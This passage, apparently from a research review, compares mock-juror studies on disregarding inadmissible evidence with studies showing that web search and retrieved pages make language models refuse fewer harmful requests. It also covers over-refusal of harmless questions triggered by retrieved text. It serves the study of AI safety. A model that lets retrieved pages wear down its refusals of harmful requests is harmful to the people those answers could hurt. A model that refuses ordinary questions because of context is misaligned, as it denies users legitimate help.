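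American courts presume that jurors follow instructions to disregard evidence. Justice Robert Jackson called this idea "unmitigated fiction" in a 1949 opinion, quoted in Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025), an article for trial lawyers. Psychologists test the presumption with mock jurors, who read or listen to an invented case and give a verdict. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and an instruction to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. In a passage reproduced in the Stetson article, Steblay and colleagues describe the remaining effect as small but "quite robust". As with corrections, we cannot tell from the small size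 of the remaining effect what fraction of the original is left.

A more recent study makes it possible to calculate that fraction. Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, recruited 1,432 people in the United States for a series of online experiments. Participants listened to about five minutes of evidence against a man accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. The researchers had chosen a deliberately ambiguous case. Some participants also heard about an unauthorised wiretap in which the defendant admitted the theft. Of these, some received no instruction and the rest received one of four:

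- a plain instruction to disregard the recording;
- an explanation that the police had no warrant and had violated the defendant's constitutional rights;
- a statement that it is difficult to disregard something one has heard, with a request to make an effort;
- the offer of a 50-cent bonus for giving the same verdict as most people who had never heard about the recording.

The odds ratios in the paper convert into these conviction rates and shares.

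| What participants heard | Guilty verdicts | Residual share |
|---|---|---|
| No recording | 56% | 0 |
| Recording, no instruction | 94% | 1 |
| Recording, plain instruction | 82% | 0.69 |
| Recording, legal reason | 83% | 0.70 |
| Recording, request to make an effort | 75% | 0.49 |
| Recording, bonus | 75% | 0.51 |

All four instructions reliably lowered convictions, but none brought them back down to 56 per cent. The request to make an effort lowered them most. Like the specific warning in the minibus experiment, it described the error people were likely to make. But each instruction had only about 88 participants, so the gap between 82 and 75 per cent could be due to chance.

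The bonus result is difficult to interpret because most people who had not heard about the recording voted guilty. A juror who correctly imagined their verdict would have voted guilty too, so the 75 per cent doesn't show that people fail to ignore evidence even when paid to ignore it.

The shares also depend on whether we measure the effect in plain rates or in the logarithm of the odds. A fall of only 12 percentage points, from 94 to 82 per cent, cuts the odds of a guilty verdict from 16 to 1 to less than 5 to 1. On the logarithmic scale, the plain instruction leaves a share of 0.51 instead of 0.69, and the request to make an effort leaves 0.33 instead of 0.49. The same problem arises with any model that refuses nearly all requests or nearly none. Shares calculated from plain rates can be compared with one another, but both scales are worth checking when the rates are close to 0 or 100 per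 cent.

### When the evidence did no harm

Engel and colleagues first planned to study a different kind of inadmissible evidence, the defendant's criminal record. They tried five versions, varying the source (a co-worker or a police officer) and the similarity of the earlier crimes. None made a guilty verdict reliably more likely, so the instructions had no bias to remove. Asking people to make an effort may even have led them to overcorrect, with about 40 per cent choosing a guilty verdict, compared with 56 per cent among people who knew nothing of the record. That difference was borderline significant, and was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

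In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) used a case about a fatal shooting in a bar, with an old conviction as the inadmissible evidence. Their first study, with 322 participants, tested four additions to the judge's instruction to disregard it. The defence lawyer questioned why the prosecution had raised the conviction, the judge explained why it was irrelevant, jurors promised in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence, or jurors wrote advice for future jurors. None of these had a reliable effect alone, but all four together seemed to help.

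A second study, with 624 participants, compared the combination with ordinary practice. The conviction rate was 43.5 per cent among people who never heard about the old conviction, 44.7 per cent among those who heard about it without any objection, 46.5 per cent with the judge's instruction and 37.2 per cent with the combination. Hearing about the old conviction raised the rate by only 1.2 percentage points, so there was almost no bias to correct, and calculating the share of bias that remained would be meaningless.

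Sandberg and colleagues see early promise in the package. Convictions were lower with it than with the instruction alone, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. On the usual two-sided test, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance was 0.098. The conviction rate with the package was also about six points below the rate for people who had heard nothing, so the package may have made jurors more reluctant to convict in general, much as a stern prompt can make a model refuse all kinds of requests.

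How hard evidence is to ignore seems to depend on what it is. In *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence*, Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) found that mock jurors ignored neutral evidence but kept using unusual evidence. A recorded confession is also more memorable and more informative than an old conviction. However, the Stetson article cites a 1985 study by Wissler and Saks in which a defendant's criminal record made conviction more likely and the judge's instruction did not correct for it.

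An instruction to disregard information can also draw attention to it. Sandberg and colleagues describe an early case from the University of Chicago's jury project in the 1950s. Mock jurors who heard that a defendant was insured and were then told to ignore it awarded higher damages than jurors who heard the same fact without an objection. According to *Beyond Instructions to Disregard*, an objection shows jurors that a lawyer is worried about the testimony, which makes it seem more important. Other psychologists attribute this to the effort of suppressing a thought, which can bring it to mind more often, or to resentment when a judge restricts what jurors may consider. Later evidence suggests that backfiring is the exception. In the wiretap experiment, even the plain instruction had an effect in the intended direction.

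### Does it help to give a reason?

Steblay and colleagues concluded that jurors may comply more when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible. For evidence that favoured the prosecution, instructions worked less well if the judge gave no reason or said the evidence had been obtained illegally. This fits the wiretap experiment, where an explanation based on the defendant's constitutional rights worked no better than a plain instruction.

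In a 1997 experiment by Kassin and Sommers, mock jurors considered the case of a man accused of killing his ex-wife and a neighbour. The evidence was weak apart from an intercepted phone call in which he confessed. Many jurors voted not guilty when the judge excluded the call because the recording was too poor to understand. Guilty votes were far more common when the judge excluded it because the police had no warrant. A sensible juror would give an unintelligible recording little weight even without an instruction, but a clear recording made without a warrant is still good evidence, although the law forbids using it.

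Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally "Biased"*, argue that people use forbidden information mainly because they want to. They replicated the 1997 finding with 571 participants. Guilty votes fell in an added group, where the judge explained what would follow if courts allowed searches without warrants. Chicago Booth Review's *You Can't Ignore What You Already Know—Unless You Really Want To* (2019) reports that jurors were more likely to disregard the call when the explanation was more detailed. Engel and colleagues told their participants only that the police had violated a right. That may be why giving a legal reason had no additional effect in their study, although the cases differed in other ways too.

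Another of Dietvorst and Simonsohn's experiments tests willingness more directly. They asked people whether they would use the correct answer to a question when guessing how someone else would respond, then gave the answer to a random half. The answer affected the guesses only of people who had said they would use it. If unwillingness explains most of the failure to disregard information, a good enough reason to disregard it should bring the residual share close to 0.

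Other findings suggest that willingness is not enough. Judges have professional reasons to follow the rules of evidence, but Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, found that they also struggled to ignore inadmissible information. Ecker and colleagues cite an experiment in which mock jurors disregarded such information in their verdicts but not when judging how aggressive the defendant was. In their own second experiment, Ecker and colleagues asked 17 students whether they had believed the correction. The ten who believed it made 1.30 references to elderly passengers on average, and the seven who doubted it made 1.29. These groups are tiny, but they give no sign that the remaining references came from people who had chosen to keep the old story. Some people are probably unwilling to disregard information and others unable to, in proportions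 that vary with the task.

This also qualifies Connor Desai and Reimers's finding that explaining where the misinformation came from did not help. Their readers already knew that the claim was false, so learning its origin gave them no further reason to drop it, whereas a juror who has heard a clear confession still needs a reason to disregard it.

### What this predicts for a warned model

If models respond as people do, a prompt-based warning should recover some, but not all, of the refusals lost to retrieval. The residual shares for single warnings and instructions, from 0.42 to 0.70, roughly indicate how much of the effect might remain. These shares come from only two stories, and in both, people knew exactly what to set aside. The minibus result suggests that the share is close to 1 when people don't know this.

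The forecast that a specific prompt will work better than a vague one is based mainly on the minibus experiment, where the shares were 0.42 and 0.66. The wiretap experiment gives weaker support. In it, people who were told how hard it is to disregard evidence did somewhat better than people who were simply told to disregard it.

The reason given for disregarding information should matter as well. People discount information most readily when they learn that it is unreliable, but an operator can't truthfully give that reason for an accurate encyclopedia article. The obvious substitute is to cite a rule, but doing so added nothing in the wiretap experiment. A better example for a prompt to follow may be Dietvorst and Simonsohn's judge, who explained what would happen if the court allowed the evidence.

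## How does web retrieval change what a model refuses?

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that giving a language model retrieved text can make its answers less safe. They tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, both with and without five Wikipedia passages in the context. Developers add passages like these, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), because a model with a source to draw on invents fewer facts. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3 per cent of the questions (about 17) without the passages and 9.2 per cent (about 510) with them.

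Harmful answers in the retrieved passages can't account for all of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers. In 94.7 per cent of cases, none of the five passages contained a harmful answer. If that share holds across all the questions, roughly 300 had a passage that did. Even if the model had copied every one of those, some 200 of its unsafe answers would have come from somewhere else. An and colleagues suggest that a harmless passage on a dangerous subject can lead a model to use what it learned about that subject in training.

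These figures count unsafe answers, not refusals. A model that refuses less usually gives more unsafe answers, but it can accept a harmful request and write nothing dangerous. The study by Yu and colleagues is the most detailed source on refusal rates.

### Five models and three search agents

Yu and colleagues tested four open models, which anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The open models, which have 3 to 7 billion parameters, were Qwen2.5-3B, LLaMA3.2-3B, Gemma3-4B and Mistral0.3-7B. Each model answered first without retrieved text and then as part of each of three agents, programs in which the model decides whether to search and what to search for. One agent searched Wikipedia. The other two, which run on Agno and AutoGen software, searched the open web through DuckDuckGo.

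The requests came from four test sets:

- BBQ, with 538 questions about social stereotypes;
- AIR-Bench 2024, with 424 requests from its discrimination category;
- XSTest, with 200 unsafe requests on subjects such as violence and fraud;
- SafeArena, with 250 harmful tasks for web agents, such as spreading misinformation.

Fewer refusals on BBQ are weaker evidence of lost safety than fewer refusals on XSTest or SafeArena. BBQ's original questions follow short invented stories that no search could find, so Yu and colleagues cut them down to bare comparisons, such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. A model can answer that question by looking up labour statistics and reporting them, which is not obviously wrong.

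Another language model, Prometheus-7B, graded the replies from 1 to 5 against written criteria. For refusals, the lowest grade went to a reply that simply fulfilled the request and the highest to a considerate refusal that offered some other help. Yu and colleagues compared these grades with human judgments on 50 items per category. Agreement on refusals had a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough for averages over hundreds of replies. But they acknowledge that the judge may give higher grades to certain styles of response, which matters here because retrieval changes an answer's style as well as its content.

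### How far refusals fell

Averaging the published refusal rates over the five models gives these figures.

| Test set | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web (Agno) | Web (AutoGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| XSTest | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| SafeArena | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The refusal rate fell below the baseline in all 60 comparisons, one for each combination of five models, four test sets and three agents. Some of the drops, such as those for GPT-4o-mini on AIR-Bench, are small enough to be chance, but if chance explained all of them, the rate would have risen in at least a few comparisons.

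Most of the drop in refusals occurs with access to Wikipedia alone. Across the four test sets, the average refusal rate falls from 0.87 without retrieval to 0.66 with Wikipedia and 0.63 or 0.64 with the open web. The small difference between Wikipedia and the open web suggests that dangerous pages are not the main cause of the drop.

The way developers connect a model to a search tool can also affect how often it refuses. Qwen refused 96% of the XSTest requests on its own, 82% with the AutoGen web agent and 55% with the Agno one, although both agents used the same search engine. LLaMA refused about 88% with either agent. A single figure for the effect of web search on a model can leave out a good deal of this variation.

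Yu and colleagues also tested versions of the four open models whose parameters had been edited to make them refuse less. They write that ordinary models with retrieval often behave less safely than these "uncensored" versions without it. For refusals, this is true only on the bias questions from BBQ and AIR-Bench, where the ordinary models with a search agent refused less than their uncensored versions in 14 of 24 comparisons. On XSTest and SafeArena, they did so in none of 24. The ordinary models with retrieval still refused 79% of the XSTest requests on average, compared with 52% for the uncensored ones.

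One other experiment is an exception. LLaMA received Wikipedia passages that a program had picked by similarity of meaning, a common setup in company systems. Its refusal rate fell from 0.97 to 0.68 on XSTest and from 0.82 to 0.36 on SafeArena. On both benchmarks, it refused less often than the uncensored version.

### Is it the text or the task?

To find out what causes the loss, Yu and colleagues varied the search but kept the same model, LLaMA3.2-3B. The simplest agent made one query and read one Wikipedia document, which markedly lowered refusals on all four test sets. A second agent could search four times and read ten documents each time, but it refused only slightly less often than the first.

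A third agent searched just as often but wrote better queries. Its first five results contained 49.7 per cent of the relevant documents, compared with 16.8 per cent for the second agent. Refusals barely changed, and some of the safety scores were slightly better. Yu and colleagues conclude that the presence of retrieved text, not its amount or accuracy, makes the agents less safe.

The experiment doesn't quite establish that. The researchers measured search quality on HoVer, a collection of factual claims to check, so nobody knows how much better the third agent's pages were for the harmful requests. More importantly, all three agents were told to search and then answer, and all three read pages they had searched for. No agent got an empty result or an unrelated page. The design therefore can't separate the effect of reading a page from the effect of working as a search agent, which Yu and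 colleagues propose as one explanation.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) provided part of the missing comparison in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They asked five open models (7 to 14 billion parameters) 346 harmful questions, with Wikipedia pages placed directly in the models' context. In one condition a page contained the answer, and in another the pages were random and harmless, on subjects such as arboretums. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered accurately.

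| Model | No pages | A page with the answer | Random pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 2.3 |

An accurate answer isn't always harmful, since some of these questions can be answered by describing a historical event. But safety ratings, decided by majority vote among three automated judges, followed the same order, with every model least safe when the page contained the answer and safest with random pages. So extra text in the context doesn't by itself make a model less safe. Pages on the right subject but without the answer had mixed effects, and most models stayed close to their baseline.

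This is compatible with the results of Yu and colleagues, whose agents wrote their own queries and so would seldom have read anything irrelevant. It also resembles the experiment with the shop across the street, where students remembered the paint and gas but rarely used them to explain the fire. In both cases, information has to be relevant to the question to affect the answer.

A model's behaviour without retrieval only roughly predicts its behaviour with retrieval. An and colleagues concluded that models that are safest on their own tend to be safest with retrieved passages. Phi-4 fits that pattern, but Indira Saravanan and Fraser ranked Qwen-2.5-7B third safest of five models without pages and least safe when a page held the answer.

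The models that were better at using pages for ordinary questions tended to give less harmful answers, with a correlation of −0.70, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps the more capable models also had better safety training. With only five models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

### Refusing and failing to find

Random pages made the models safer partly because the models sometimes replied only that the pages didn't cover the request. In one example from Indira Saravanan and Fraser, Phi-4 without retrieval declines a request because it concerns serious harm, and suggests where to find support. With random pages in its context, it replies that the documents are about gardening and do not mention the subject. A simple count would record both replies as refusals, but the second would disappear as soon as the search found a page on the subject.

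A language model sorted the refusals by reason, and its labels matched human labels 85 per cent of the time. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common as the pages became less relevant. Studies that don't separate these refusals from others will overstate how much caution a model keeps when it can search.

The error also makes warnings seem more effective than they are. The earlier invented example had a baseline of 0.90 and a residual share of 0.33. If the model with retrieval also fails to find anything for another 5 per cent of the requests, and the researcher counts these as refusals, the recorded refusal rate rises from 0.60 to 0.65 without the safety instruction and from 0.80 to 0.85 with it. The residual share then falls to 0.05 / 0.25, or 0.20, although the instruction had the same effect as before.

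### Whether the model searches at all

A search agent can also decline a request before it reads anything. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) compared agents that could choose whether to search with a simpler system that always added passages from Wikipedia. For 313 requests from the StrongREJECT test set, the table gives the percentage of answers that another language model judged harmful.

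| Model | No retrieval | Passages always added | Search optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.3 | 70.4 | 52.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.3 | 51.0 | 27.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 8.8 | 17.3 | 7.9 |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | 1.9 | 11.4 | 11.2 |

This independently confirms that retrieval makes harmful answers more common, with one exception. The largest Qwen model was no more harmful as a search agent than on its own. Its rate of harmful answers doubled when it was given the passages whether or not it searched, so not searching had apparently protected it in part.

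That complicates the comparison with people, because everyone in the misinformation condition of the fire experiment read about the paint and gas, while an agent refuses some requests without reading a page. The system that always adds passages is closer to the human experiments, and it shows the larger effect in the three Qwen models.

Zhan and colleagues found that the agent gave harmful answers most often after sending an unsafe search query and, on the two test sets of plainly worded requests, least often when it had not searched. Some of this difference must be due to selection, because a model already inclined to help with a harmful request is also more likely to search for dangerous details. Harmful answers also remained common when the researchers applied two simple filters, which suggests that the searches and pages are not the whole cause. Without filters, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B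 that they had trained to answer factual questions with search gave harmful answers to 36.3 per cent of the StrongREJECT requests. Removing unsafe documents from its results lowered the figure to 35.2 per cent, and blocking unsafe queries lowered it to 31.1 per cent.

Further training worked far better. Zhan and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers to ordinary questions, for safe and helpful replies to harmful ones, and for safe search queries. Harmful answers to the StrongREJECT requests fell to 0.2 per cent, while accuracy on a set of trivia questions stayed at 54.9 per cent. Giving a model a search tool therefore doesn't have to make it refuse less. But the trained model searched on only 4.9 per cent of the StrongREJECT requests, down from 68.6 per cent, so it mostly learned to avoid searching on harmful requests. These figures don't show whether it would still refuse with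 a relevant page already in its context.

### Larger models lose less

Most of these models have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and all date from 2025 or earlier. Yu and colleagues checked whether size matters by running their Wikipedia agent on four versions of Google's Gemma. These are the average refusal rates over the four test sets.

| Gemma model | No retrieval | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
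| 1 billion parameters | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 4 billion | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 12 billion | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 27 billion | 0.95 | 0.78 |

The three larger models look identical without retrieval. Only the test with Wikipedia shows that the largest is safer, so a developer who tested refusals without a search tool would miss the difference.

How much refusals drop also depends on the kind of request. The largest Gemma refused every XSTest request without retrieval and 94% of them with Wikipedia. On SafeArena's web tasks, its refusal rate fell from 91% to 70%. Refusals may well drop less in current commercial models than in any of the Gemma models tested, but results from four sizes of one model are not enough to estimate how much less.

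If they do lose fewer refusals, the residual share will be too unstable to show how a warning affects them. The largest Gemma lost only 12 refusals on the 200 XSTest requests. Researchers would need many more requests, or harder ones on which retrieval still makes a clear difference.

### When retrieved text makes a model refuse

Yu and colleagues gave LLaMA 250 harmless requests. Its answers scored 4.39 out of 5 for safety without retrieval and 4.45 with web search, a difference well within chance. Search therefore did not make the answers more harmful. The score measures harmful content, not refusals, so it doesn't show whether the model refused more or fewer of the requests.

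A model may refuse a harmless question because of the text retrieved with it. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) reports a test that included 263 harmless questions, such as how to design a secure application. Each question came with three, five or seven passages, and the researchers varied whether none, some or all of them were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4 per cent of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7 per cent.

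In a Llama model, sets of harmless passages had little effect on refusals, but each additional harmful passage made a refusal more likely. The model declined questions about chemistry most often, followed by medicine and law.

The 53.4 per cent is not an estimate of what web search does in practice, because Maskey and colleagues planted the harmful passages, and a live search for advice on secure software would rarely return so many. They also had no baseline without passages. They instructed the models to answer only from the passages, so a model given only harmful text may have declined because it had no usable material.

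Retrieved text can make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request, but harmful retrieved text can make it more likely to refuse. Both effects can occur on the same request if a search for something dangerous returns an openly dangerous page. They can offset each other in an average refusal rate, so the average may understate how strongly retrieved text affects a model. Researchers who use harmless requests to check a warning therefore need to include the same pages in the context.

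### Chatbots in public use

There is little direct evidence from commercial products. Yu and colleagues tested one, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It refused 42% of the BBQ questions and 79% of the XSTest requests, compared with 92% and 97% for the baseline. A plain web-search agent refused 76% and 88%. Yu and colleagues believe Operator's refusals fell further because it had a wider range of tools and acted more independently. They may be right, but they do not name the baseline model, so the comparison may also mix two different models.

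NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, audits leading chatbots by asking them about false claims in the news. Its audits seem to show that chatbots stopped refusing to answer once they could search the web. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the chatbots gave no answer to 31 per cent of the prompts in August 2024 and answered every one in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18 to 35 per cent. NewsGuard connects both changes to the spread of web search.

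The year looks better if non-answers count as failures. The press release from NewsGuard (2025) reports that the failure rate on this measure fell from 49 to 35 per cent, so chatbots corrected the false claim in 65 per cent of replies, up from 51. Corrections replaced roughly half of the lost non-answers, and falsehoods replaced the rest.

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that, besides adding search, developers had updated their chatbots to respond to more prompts instead of declining. That change would have reduced non-answers even without a search tool. In many of the earlier non-answers, the chatbots had cited a cut-off date in their training data. A chatbot that says it doesn't know about last week's news is not refusing for safety reasons, and a search tool is the proper remedy.

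The results also vary too much over time and across products to support fine comparisons. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports 5 per cent non-answers and 20 per cent false claims. A month later, the figure for false claims was 35 per cent. Euronews (2025) reports that Perplexity's rate of false claims rose from 0 to 46 per cent over the year, while Mistral's stayed at 37 per cent. Perplexity has searched the web since its launch, so the introduction of search can't explain its rise.

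Later audits don't settle the matter. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a false-claim rate of more than 28 per cent. The public page for the next audit, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), gives no rates and offers the full report through a download form.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots corrected the narratives about three-quarters of the time. NPR sorted the replies into corrections, muddled answers and failures, with no category for refusals, and did not repeat the questions with search turned off.

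All of these audits concern false claims in the news, where the best reply is usually a correction. Developers' safety reports are more relevant to harmful requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that 98.76 per cent of responses to requests that violate the company's rules were harmless, and breaks this figure down by whether the model used extended thinking. Breaking it down by whether the model searched the web would give the rates with and without retrieval. For the newer Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests. These rates count safe answers as well as refusals, so they could stay high even if refusals fell.

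None of these studies and audits compares how often a current commercial model refuses the same harmful requests with web search on and off. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out because sending them hundreds of harmful questions would have broken the providers' terms of service and could have led to a ban. They ask researchers with internal access to run the test and publish the results.

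## Does it matter what the retrieved page says?

Yu and colleagues concluded that the loss of refusals is "largely independent of retrieved context itself". If that is right, models are very unlike the readers of the fire story, who blamed the paint and gas because they had read that the closet contained them. But the conclusion goes further than the experiments, which varied only how many pages one small model read and how good its search queries were. They did not vary the pages' subject or stance (whether a page opposes, is neutral towards or supports the requested behaviour).

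### Pages for and against

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, varied both. For each of 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, they looked for one relevant web page at each of five stance levels, and they found 1,405 real pages in total. They tested eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each request came with the address of one page, which the model could fetch with a tool. The researchers served saved copies, so every model read the same text.

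GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). On a sample of 400 answers, its grades agreed fairly well with a human annotator's (weighted kappa 0.74). The table gives the averages over the eight models.

| What the model read | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Level 1: opposes the behaviour | 2.25 |
| Level 2: discusses it without providing what the user wants | 2.73 |
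| Level 3: provides part of it | 2.71 |
| Level 4: provides most of it | 2.71 |
| Level 5: provides all of it | 2.91 |
| A page on an unrelated subject | 1.72 |

Even pages that argued against the behaviour led to more harmful answers than no page. Nawal and colleagues call this the Safe Source Paradox. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B refused to write war propaganda into an encyclopedia article. After fetching a fact-check that debunked the same propaganda, it wrote the passage and added references that the fact-check did not contain.

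Unrelated pages produced no such rise, although they covered dangerous subjects. The researchers paired fifteen pages about cash-machine malware, the drug MDMA and a Linux security flaw with requests about other things. Text on a dangerous subject therefore makes a model less safe only when the request is about the same subject.

The word "stance" is a little misleading here. GPT-4 scored each page by how completely it would fulfil the request if a model had given it as an answer, so a neutral encyclopedia article with all the details would score 5 and an enthusiastic forum post without any would score 2. Only level 1 has much to do with opposition, and the other levels measure how much the page supplies. The flat stretch in the table is therefore surprising. Going from an opposing page to one that merely discusses the subject adds 0.48 points, but going from there to a page that provides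 everything adds only 0.18. Pages at different levels also differ in length, source and vocabulary, so stance may not explain all of these increases.

### How large is the paradox?

Opposing pages clearly increased harmfulness in five of the eight models: the three smaller Qwen2.5 models, Granite-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini. In each of these, the 95 per cent interval for the increase excludes zero. Gemma-3-12B was slightly less harmful with an opposing page than without one.

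The average rise of 0.45 points may also be too high. For all four Qwen models, the rise in the main results lies outside the interval the paper gives for it. For Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the rise is 0.97, but the interval runs from 0.44 to 0.87. The same mismatch appears when the paper compares all fetched pages with no page, but not when it compares two ways of delivering a page. The main results and the intervals therefore probably use different no-retrieval scores for these models. Using the midpoint of each interval instead gives an average rise of about 0.26 across the eight models.

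Commercial models other than Google's showed smaller effects. Opposing pages raised the score by 0.07 points for both o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.09 for GPT-4, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. Claude's average without a page was 1.00, the lowest possible, so its score could not have fallen.

These averages leave out requests for copyrighted text, where opposing pages had the reverse effect, lowering the score by 1.75 to 3.38 points for Claude, DeepSeek and both Gemini models. Nawal and colleagues exclude these requests because the opposing pages usually discussed copyright enforcement, not the work the user wanted. That is a fair reason, but if we include copyright and weight each reported category by its number of requests, the average change becomes negative for all four models. The average for the open models includes copyright, so the two sets of figures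 are not directly comparable.

Even with these caveats, an opposing page gives no dependable protection, so letting a model retrieve only responsible sources is not a reliable way to keep it safe. The evidence for the stronger claim, that such pages make models in general less safe, comes largely from a few small open models.

A follow-up, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), used somewhat newer models but only pages at level 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21.3 per cent of 296 harmful requests in English and gave harmful answers to 44.4 per cent of those. Claude Sonnet 4 fetched more often (49.2 per cent) but then gave harmful answers less often (21.4 per cent). For GPT-4.1, both figures were between 46 and 47 per cent. The study had no baseline without retrieval, so we can't tell how many of these harmful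 answers the pages caused.

### The page supplies the answer

The simplest explanation for why a model stops refusing is that it repeats an answer it finds on the page. The RAG-Safety-Bench results fit this explanation, since all five models that Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested were least safe when a page contained the answer.

Their more informative condition used pages on the same subject as the question that did not contain the answer, which an automated check confirmed. With these pages, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as harmful as without pages, or less so, and Phi-4 was slightly more harmful. Only Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly more harmful. The model usually received three of these pages but only one page in the condition with the answer, so the amount of text can't explain why the pages without the answer did less harm.

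An and colleagues found a similar difference in their larger test with Wikipedia passages. They split each model's results by whether any retrieved passage contained unsafe material. These are the percentages of unsafe answers for four of their eleven models.

| Model | No passages | Safe passages | At least one unsafe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
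| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

Unsafe passages clearly make models less likely to refuse, though part of the difference may come from the questions. Most of the unsafe passages concerned malware, and models may be more willing to answer questions about malware whatever the passage says.

Even so, 81.8 per cent of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came with passages classed as safe. Some of those passages may still have been useful to someone with bad intentions, since An and colleagues counted a passage as unsafe only if two automated judges agreed that it was. They also saw models use harmless passages to produce harmful answers. For example, one model turned a text on countering climate change denial into material for a speech promoting that denial.

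The answer on the page seems to matter much more in RAG-Safety-Bench than in the experiment with five stance levels, which may be because the requests differ. Indira Saravanan and Fraser's questions are about particular facts from particular Wikipedia articles, and without a page the models answered only 6 to 26 per cent of them correctly. Many HarmBench requests are for something a model can compose by itself, such as a piece of misinformation, so a page can make little difference by supplying it.

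### The topic calls up the answer

Nawal and colleagues prefer the explanation that a page on the right subject makes it easier to bring out what the model learned in training, whatever position the page takes. An and colleagues made a similar suggestion.

To test this, Nawal and colleagues looked at 100 requests for each of two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B. An opposing page made the answer more harmful in 26 and 28 cases respectively. About nine in ten three-word sequences in those answers did not appear on the page. A paraphrase of the page would also use new sequences, so the researchers obtained a second answer from each model with its tendency to refuse removed and no page in its context. Where this second answer was harmful, the answer given with the opposing page shared more of its vocabulary with the second answer than with the page in 11 of 14 cases for the smaller model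 and 10 of 11 for the larger.

They also replaced the dangerous terms in the opposing pages with neutral ones but kept the warnings. They then measured how likely each model was to begin its answer with a word typical of refusals.

| What the model read | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Opposing page | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Opposing page, dangerous terms replaced | 0.65 | 0.81 |
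| Unrelated page | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Replacing the terms restored most of the lost probability, so the page's subject matter caused much of the effect. However, the measure is crude because its list of refusal words includes "I" and "As", which begin many answers that aren't refusals, and answers drawn from a document tend to open differently from other answers. The number of cases is also unclear. The paper reports 50 per model for this test, but they come from the same 100 requests in which it found only 26 and 28.

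The page's subject seems to matter more than its exact words. In their follow-up, Nawal and colleagues translated only the page, into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili, and left the request in English. Harmful answers did not become consistently more or less common. The average change was −0.9 percentage points in four small models and −3.1 in four commercial ones, so any effect the pages had on these models mostly remained after translation.

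One result fits the explanation poorly. If opposing pages bring out stored knowledge, they should most affect the requests that the model can answer from memory. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an opposing page made the answer more harmful for 15.6 per cent of those requests, but for 34.5 per cent of the requests that the model could not answer harmfully even with its refusals removed. Nawal and colleagues reply that the model was already more harmful on the requests it could answer, which left less room for a rise. That is possible, but the percentages imply that 19 of the 26 cases involved requests the model had not been able to answer from memory. That count also conflicts with the 14 cases in the vocabulary comparison, all of which required a harmful answer from memory, so at least one of the counts must be wrong.

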